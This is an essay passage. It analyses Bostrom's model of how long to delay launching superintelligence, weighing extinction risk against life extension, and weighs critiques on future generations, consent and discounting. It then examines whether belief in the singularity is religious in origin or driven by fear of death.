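The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. But nobody knows how large the risk is today or how quickly research is reducing it. Even if research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best delay ranges from none to nearly 14 years, depending on today's risk.

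The calculation so far values a year of life equally whether it comes now or much later. Many people care less about later years, which economists represent with a discount rate. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as this one. The 1,400 years then become equivalent to 33 and the 40 years to 18, so the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model drops from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. For a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

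Extra years may also be worth less and less as a life gets longer. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom represents this with a curve from health economics on which doubling a life makes it only about 67 per cent more valuable. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. The limit without discounting is still 93 per cent. However, researchers derived the curve from choices about ordinary lifespans, so it may not describe how people would value centuries.

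If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life today, that would be a reason to launch sooner. In the 20 per cent example, combining this assumption with the 3 per cent discount removes the delay. If extra years are also assumed to have diminishing value, the delay is 1.1 years.

### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. After that, he expects progress to slow as researchers run out of easy problems.

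In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent over the following year, and 5 per cent a year for the next five. A starting risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 14 per cent after 3.6 months and 10.5 per cent after 1.3 years. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by only half a percentage point, while about 2.5 per cent of people would die, so the best pause is 1.3 years. If such a system would otherwise be five years away, the best course under the model would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

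Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the capability and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment. A pause that comes too early could waste the opportunity and make people less willing to stop later. It could also drive the work into military programmes or to less careful developers, or become a permanent ban. Bostrom finds a pause more attractive if the leading developer uses its own lead to work on safety, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years unless competitors agree to stop too.

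The advice also depends on developers being able to tell how dangerous their system is. Bostrom models a series of imperfect safety tests on a system whose initial risk of killing everyone is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. In the scenario above, a perfectly rational decision-maker who uses these tests pauses for about 5 years on average, up from 3.9 without them, and launches at an average risk of 21 per cent, down from 23.

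### People who do not yet exist

The most common objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. In the forum discussion, the commenter habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a remote chance of immortality. If any of them had taken that bet and lost, nobody now alive would have been born.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics, though he would not endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks it makes sense to work out what each part implies separately. He added that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that, but said giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

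The person-affecting view is not simply selfish. People who never exist do not suffer from missing out on life, and a parent who would risk nothing to create more people might risk a great deal to save a living child. Even on this view, what existing people want matters, and many of them want humanity to continue, though how strongly is uncertain. One commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

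A little concern for future generations changes the result substantially. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all those generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 18.6 per cent to about 6.

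The impersonal view goes much further. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time. That amounts to a million years of future life for each person alive today. If those years count fully, building superintelligence now is better than never building it only if

(1 − p) × (1,400 + 1,000,000) > 40 + 1,000,000,

which puts the limit at about 0.14 per cent, or one chance in 700. If developers can wait, the best delay in the 20 per cent example is about 80 years. By then roughly 86 per cent of the people now alive would have died, at the model's constant death rate.

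This calculation assumes that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. Bostrom points out that superintelligence could also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases and war. If those dangers had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year until superintelligence removed them, the best delay would fall to about 29 years. So the impersonal view does not generally rule out building superintelligence, but it supports waiting for decades instead of months.

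### Preferences and consent

The surgery comparison breaks down because a patient decides on the operation for herself, and if it fails, only she dies. Jan Kulveit objected in the forum discussion that Bostrom's model leaves out what the patient wants and gives the decision to a planner who adds up years of life. Ordinary people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and life to remain something they can understand.

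Bostrom does consider love for other people. Grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people might prefer an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. That may be right for families now alive, but it leaves out what people want for generations not yet born.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström admires much of Bostrom's earlier work but considers this paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that a launch should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and calls it shockingly elitist that the paper never mentions consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but the model doesn't rule it out, because its figures are based on assumptions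 about what years of life are worth, and not on asking people whether they would take this gamble.

Bostrom partly answered Kulveit by arguing that anyone can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. He also expects that the decision will not come from the most legitimate process, so it helps to know which timing to push for. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but consent still matters because the best date differs from person to person. In the 20 per cent example, someone with 10 years left should want to launch at once, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years. An immediate launch would make the younger person take a bigger risk than is good for her so that the older one does not miss out.

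Bostrom thinks fairness favours older people. Those who are old, ill or poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would launch superintelligence earlier. Someone who believes 70 years make a full life would reach the opposite conclusion, because the old have already had their share and the young could lose theirs. Bostrom rejects that belief, partly because very old people do not seem to share it. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

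People who die during a delay have not consented either. One commenter compared a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Another replied that blocking a cure takes away a possible benefit rather than harming someone. Most people think killing is worse than failing to save, at least when the same number of people die. If they are right, the model's limits are too high, because it counts deaths from a launch and deaths from a delay as equally bad.

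Häggström also objects that Bostrom says his analysis implies no particular policy, yet gives advice about speed. Bostrom can then always answer that he was only exploring one point of view, while readers in positions of power conclude that they should hurry. The criticism seems partly justified. Bostrom clearly states the restriction to existing people in the title and opening sections, but his advice to move swiftly depends on that restriction and would not hold under the impersonal calculation above.

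### Other ways to stay alive

The model assumes that success brings therapies for everyone on the day of launch. Trials would probably delay them, but this makes little difference to the result. If the therapies took 20 years, about 39 per cent of people would die before receiving them, and the limit in the simplest model would still be 95 per cent.

Whether people get the therapies at all matters more. If survivors had only a one-in-ten chance of a 1,400-year life expectancy and otherwise kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77 per cent. The figures are the same if the therapies certainly arrive but only a tenth of people can have them. If only 3,000 billionaires benefited, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours.

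Survivors might also be worse off than before. Another critic in the forum discussion thought a powerful few could use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. The model leaves out this possibility because its only bad outcome is death. Including fates worse than death would lower every limit.

Bostrom accepts that people would have less to gain from risking superintelligence if medicine could extend life without it. He says it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years. They would then be no more likely to die during those 50 years than they are now during a wait of less than ten. A commenter complained that the paper models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that longevity medicine has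 made slow progress so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Death rates among the old have fallen slowly, which supports his view of progress so far. The possibility that AI could speed it up is a reason to use today's AI on ageing before taking a larger risk.

Brain preservation would also make waiting less harmful, if it works and the revived person would be the same person. A commenter called quetzal_rainbow noted that Bostrom's argument for gambling on superintelligence applies even more strongly to cryonics, which endangers nobody else. Bostrom agreed that progress in preservation would favour a later launch, and thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already work, but he said that hardly anyone uses them. If everyone who died were preserved and had a 40 per cent chance of revival after a successful launch, the best delay in the 20 per cent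 example would rise from 8 months to about 5.4 years.

### Which assumption matters most

Each row of the table below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same. The limit is the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. The delay is based on a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year. The figures come from Bostrom's formulas, extended to cover therapies, preservation and future generations.

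| Changed assumption | Limit | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 8 months |
| Success brings a million years instead of 1,400 | 99.996% | 5 months |
| Success brings 60 years instead of 1,400 | 33% | 11 years |
| Survivors have a one-in-ten chance of the therapies | 77% | 2.8 years |
| People have 80 years left without superintelligence, not 40 | 94% | 6.6 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of distance | 44% | 2.6 years |
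| Everyone who dies has a 40% chance of revival after a launch | 97% | 5.4 years |
| A million years of future generations count fully | 0.14% | 80 years |

Replacing the figure of 1,400 years with a million shortens the delay by only three months, though critics often attack the figure as arbitrary. Once success is worth far more than the 40 years people already have, a larger gain hardly affects the decision. The size of the gain matters when it is modest. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit on acceptable risk falls to one third.

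The answer depends by far the most on whether future generations count. For someone who cares only about people now alive, ending death can justify a serious risk of extinction, though even then a delay is often worthwhile. If people who might live later also matter, ending death justifies launching superintelligence only once the risk is very small. People who hold either view should want faster safety research, because if the risk does not fall during a delay, people die in the meantime and nobody is made safer.

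## The singularity as a religious idea

Some critics suspect that people believe in a singularity because they hope it will end death. They think this hope also makes people willing to take risks with superintelligence. In their view, engineers who stopped believing in heaven now expect computers to provide a substitute. People jokingly call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks", after the belief of some Christians that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven before the world ends.

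The charge that the singularity is a religious idea combines three arguments, which need different kinds of evidence. The historical argument is that the idea comes from Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. The psychological argument is that fear of death leads people to predict too early a date for the singularity. The political argument is that the story benefits the companies building AI and distracts the public from the harm AI does now.

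### The parallels

In the most detailed comparison, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Geraci (2010) compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In those texts, God will soon defeat evil, set up a new kingdom and give people glorified bodies in which to live there for ever.

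Kurzweil and Moravec also expect a break in history soon. Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that this break has two stages. Just as some Christians expect Jesus to rule on earth for a thousand years before God makes a new world, Moravec expects robots to give people a life of ease before minds leave biology behind altogether.

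Both writers see the body as a handicap, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. The philosopher John Gray, reviewing one of Kurzweil's health manuals in The New York Review of Books, compared this view to that of the Gnostics, ancient religious groups who regarded people as souls trapped in a dark material world. Uploading is closer to Gnostic belief than to Christianity, because Paul, whose letters Geraci cites, expected God to raise the dead in transformed bodies, whereas an uploaded mind would leave its body behind.

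Moravec and Kurzweil expect the dead to return. They think future minds will simulate dead people so accurately that the replicas will be as good as the originals.

The weakest parallel is with an elect, a chosen group whom God will save. Kurzweil calls someone a "singularitarian" if she understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for her own life, but he does not reserve its benefits for such people. He comes closest to the idea of an elect when he predicts that those most diligent about their health will reach escape velocity first.

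Kurzweil is open about the religious side of the singularity. He writes that it will "infuse the universe with spirit". As Faruque (2026) explains in *Immortality through AI?*, Kurzweil's God would be the universe itself, rather than its creator, after intelligence had spread through all matter and made the universe self-aware.

Other people who have written about superintelligence or measured AI progress fit the pattern much less well.

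| | Kurzweil | Good (1965) | Vinge (1993) | METR's staff (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in history | 2045 | Probably before 2000 | 2005 to 2030 | No date; they measure the pace of research |
| Release from the body | Yes, by merging and uploading | No | Possible afterwards | No |
| Return of the dead | Yes, as replicas | No | No | No |
| People who understand | "Singularitarians" | No | No; it may surprise even the researchers | No |
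| Happy ending | Expected | Only if the machine is docile | Doubtful; people might die out | No forecast |

METR's staff publish margins of error, and their data could have shown no acceleration. Geraci groups other writers with Kurzweil, but one of them, the engineer Kevin Warwick, expects people to become cyborgs and keep their bodies.

In the Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse*, the essayist Ruby Thelot also treats the forecast that superintelligence will kill everyone as apocalyptic. Like Revelation, that forecast includes a catastrophe, but it doesn't include a new world or new bodies. If warnings of extinction count as religious along with promises of paradise, then a warning about an asteroid would count too.

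### Where the idea came from

Some of the links between the singularity and religion are real, although parallels alone do not show that one descends from the other, because similar ideas can arise independently. *The desire to upload* (Villegas, 2023), a theology dissertation, describes the cosmists, a Russian movement that follows the Orthodox philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov and whose members hope to resurrect their ancestors. According to Faruque, the cosmists have inspired some present-day transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits with technology.

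Another possible precursor is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit. He believed that matter was becoming increasingly conscious and would eventually become a single self-aware being at what he called the Omega Point. Kurzweil's idea of an awakened universe is very similar, though Gray saw no sign in Kurzweil's work that he knew of such thinkers.

Geraci finds further evidence of religious influence in Japan. In Shinto, the country's traditional religion, manufactured objects can be sacred, as well as trees and rivers, and Shinto priests often held ceremonies when factories installed their first robots. Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese welcome robots into public life, and he says Japan shows that there are alternatives to the Western story of escaping into a machine. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, so the comparison is only suggestive.

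The intelligence explosion has a different history. Good's argument for it does not need Revelation at any point.

Even a wholly religious origin would not make the singularity hypothesis false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". Some scientists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Most accepted it after 1965, when astronomers reported radiation left over from the hot early universe. The radiation was good evidence for the theory, regardless of what had first suggested the idea to Lemaître.

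The historical argument can still help identify which parts of a forecast to check most carefully. A writer who borrows a whole story may include parts that have no evidence of their own. For example, growth in computing power is some evidence for faster change, but none for the return of the dead or a happy ending.

Gray accepts that the resemblances do not refute Kurzweil. Gray's better objection is that Kurzweil gives evolution a purpose, the growth of order and knowledge, when Darwin's theory gives it none. This criticism would be fair even if no religion had taught anything similar. However, Kurzweil could drop the claim that evolution has a purpose and keep his forecasts about computers.

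### Does fear of death bias the forecasts?

In *Waiting for the Rapture*, a journalist at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum accused believers in the singularity of predicting great advances just soon enough to save their own lives. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, had already expressed this suspicion in 2007 as the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people who look forward to a technology tend to predict it for the latest date at which they could still be alive. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes had collected public predictions of mind uploading and found that each person predicted it for about the time they would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

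The best-known forecasters seem to fit the law. Good, born in 1916, expected an ultraintelligent machine by the time he was 83. Vinge, born in 1944, would have been 86 in 2030, the end of his predicted window. Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032, his date for escape velocity, but 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. Famous examples that fit are easy to pick, though, so a fair test needs predictions collected without regard to the forecaster's age.

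Armstrong and Sotala (2012) ran such a test in *How We're Predicting AI*. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of these. Under the law, most of the dates should fall close to the predictor's expected death, but only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of it. Dates spread evenly over the 50 years around the predictors' expected deaths would give the same share.

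AI Impacts later checked the correlation between predictors' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were about 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old only 10, so the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which means that age explains about 0.03 per cent of the variation in predicted waits.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported in 2012 that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, but this finding turned out to be wrong. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people appeared in both groups. The mistake does not affect the lifespan test, which did not separate experts from non-experts.

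The data do suggest a simpler bias. Of the 95 dates, 34 were 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. A date in that range is close enough to interest an audience but far enough off that the forecaster won't look foolish soon, whatever her age. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who made public statements also gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. Wanting attention may therefore distort forecasts more than fear of death does, or people who expect AI soon may be more likely to speak up.

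All these tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts notes that the law might still hold for uploading or the singularity. The neuroscientists' answers to the 2024 survey on memory do not fit the law, since their median date for emulating a human brain was 2125. But Maes looked at people who predicted uploading in public, and they may be more hopeful.

Recent forecasts give another reason to doubt that fear of death is the main influence. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, every group of experts in its review has shortened its estimates in recent years, and some now expect AI of roughly human ability before 2030. They probably did not all suddenly become more afraid of dying. The law has also become harder to test, because people of 30 and 70 can both expect to be alive in 2030.

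Fear of death may still affect what people want. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, asked 1,007 people to judge a story about a scientist who uploads his mind while his body dies. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.6 among people who thought nothing survives death, 4.2 among those who were unsure, and 3.9 among those who believed in an afterlife. An earlier study found that people who were more anxious about death approved more of uploading. These results fit the idea that uploading is a substitute for heaven, but the differences are small, and people can approve of uploading without expecting it soon.

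The psychological argument can also apply to the other side. Villegas explains that transhumanists use the word "deathism" for any culture that excuses death. They complain that belief in an afterlife helps people cope with dying when they could be trying to prevent it. Fear of death might make some people too ready to believe in a cure, and others who expect no cure too ready to believe that death is a blessing. Neither bias is evidence about how fast medicine will advance.

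### Living to see it

*Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* (Wiesing, 2025) gives a subtler account of the singularity's appeal. It borrows the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg's distinction between lifetime, the short span a person gets, and world-time, the long history that continues without her. Faster science makes the contrast more painful, because researchers' work goes out of date sooner and they know they will miss more. The sociologist Max Weber told scientists to resign themselves to this. Wiesing thinks that some prominent people instead divide history into a before and an after, and place the dividing line within their own lives.

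Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, is his most striking example. When Jobs had pancreatic cancer, he hoped that genetic sequencing would lead to a cure. He believed he would be either one of the first to survive cancer this way or one of the last to die of it, which would have put him at the turning point in either case. He died in 2011, and cancer still kills millions of people a year.

Wiesing compares such hopes with those of the early Christians, who expected Jesus to return while they were alive. The same hope has come back many times. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, a religious community in the English town of Bedford that believed the town was the original site of the Garden of Eden. Its last member, who expected to live there forever with Jesus, died in 2012.

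Unlike Christians, who could only prepare for the Last Judgement, engineers may be able to make the singularity come sooner. Wiesing writes that they can improve their chances of seeing it by trying to live longer, as Kurzweil does with his pills and careful diet, or by speeding up research. Wiesing thinks this is partly why people in Silicon Valley work all the time even when they could afford to work less.

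The wish to live to see the singularity could affect decisions even if it does not affect forecasts. In Bostrom's model, the fewer years someone has left, the sooner she should want to launch superintelligence. An ageing executive with this wish has the same reason to hurry, and she may be deciding for everyone else.

Wiesing's examples do not show how common the motive is. But the missed dates he lists are a reason to distrust precise dates for medical breakthroughs, whether or not the forecasters hoped to live to see them. American campaigners in 1969 wanted to defeat cancer by 1976, a leading US oncologist later promised an end to suffering from it by 2015, and Microsoft committed itself to 2026.

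### Who benefits from the story

Geraci argues that religious promises influence which technologies people pay for, whether or not the predictions are accurate. One of his examples is Singularity University, a training organisation in California that Kurzweil co-founded. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, a sceptical blogger noted that the university's courses cost as much as $25,000 and that Kurzweil also sold health supplements. The blogger wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his forecasts or was using them to sell his products.

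Warnings of disaster may also help the AI industry. The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that people who predict extinction serve the same interests as people who think superintelligence will solve every problem. Both forecasts make AI sound immensely powerful, which is good advertising. According to the National Catholic Reporter, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does, doubts that the technology deserves such fear.

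A claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. Vaccine makers profit when people believe that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. It is sensible to look for evidence from people with nothing to gain, which is a good reason to want independent evaluators inside AI companies.

Becker's argument is also less convincing when the people giving the warning want the work to stop. He criticizes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but if governments heeded its warning, AI companies would have to abandon their most ambitious plans. Whether such warnings distract from present harms is a separate question. Concern about one kind of danger need not reduce concern about the other, and researchers could study whether it does by comparing how much money and legislation each attracts.

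The comparison with religion is more useful for spotting dangerous habits of thought. Faruque reports that the sociologist James Hughes found four such habits in movements expecting a new age: hoping for perfection, despairing of any future, believing that nobody can change the outcome, and believing that one's own group has a unique mission to bring it about. The last two are especially dangerous together, because a company that considered superintelligence inevitable and trusted only itself to build it would always have a reason to race.

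### How religious thinkers respond

Villegas cites a survey by Hughes in which 62 per cent of transhumanists were atheists or agnostics and 24 per cent called themselves religious or spiritual. He compares transhumanists' hopes with the Christian theology of Teilhard and of Jürgen Moltmann, a German Protestant. He concludes that the real conflict is over supernaturalism, meaning how far God intervenes in history. Christians who think that God works only through natural processes could therefore agree with transhumanists about a great deal.

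Other Christians see the singularity as a rival faith. The theologian Michael DeLashmutt criticises the "techno-theology" of Moravec and Kurzweil, who rely on technology to free people and the universe from all limits. One problem, as Gray points out, is that a pattern disappears when every physical thing that carries it has gone. Even a universe full of intelligence might end. Christians place their hope in a God who does not depend on the universe, so their hope could outlast it, but only if such a God exists.

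Faruque's objection comes from Islamic philosophy. He praises Kurzweil's concern for health and knowledge but rejects his view of the self. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information, so a machine that carried on the pattern would be that person.
2. Information of this kind represents things.
3. A person's basic awareness of herself is not a representation. It is simply present, before she has any thoughts about herself.
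4. So a machine could copy all the information in her brain and still lack the awareness that makes her a self.

The third step has a long history. In the eleventh century the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined God creating a man in mid-air who could see, hear and touch nothing, not even his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed.

A functionalist can accept the third step and deny the fourth. Even if self-awareness comes before thought, the right organisation might produce self-awareness in silicon, as it does in a brain. Faruque believes that consciousness is not physical, so he thinks no physical organisation could be enough. His argument will persuade few people who do not already share that belief.

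Faruque also questions Kurzweil's goal. In Islamic thought, people have an innate disposition, called *fitra*, to recognise the oneness of God, and they can cultivate it through virtue. Faruque adds that a good life depends on harmony with other people and with nature. Someone could live a thousand years with a million times her present intelligence and still fail at all of this. A reader without Faruque's faith can accept that last point, because more time and intelligence do not make a person kinder to her neighbours.
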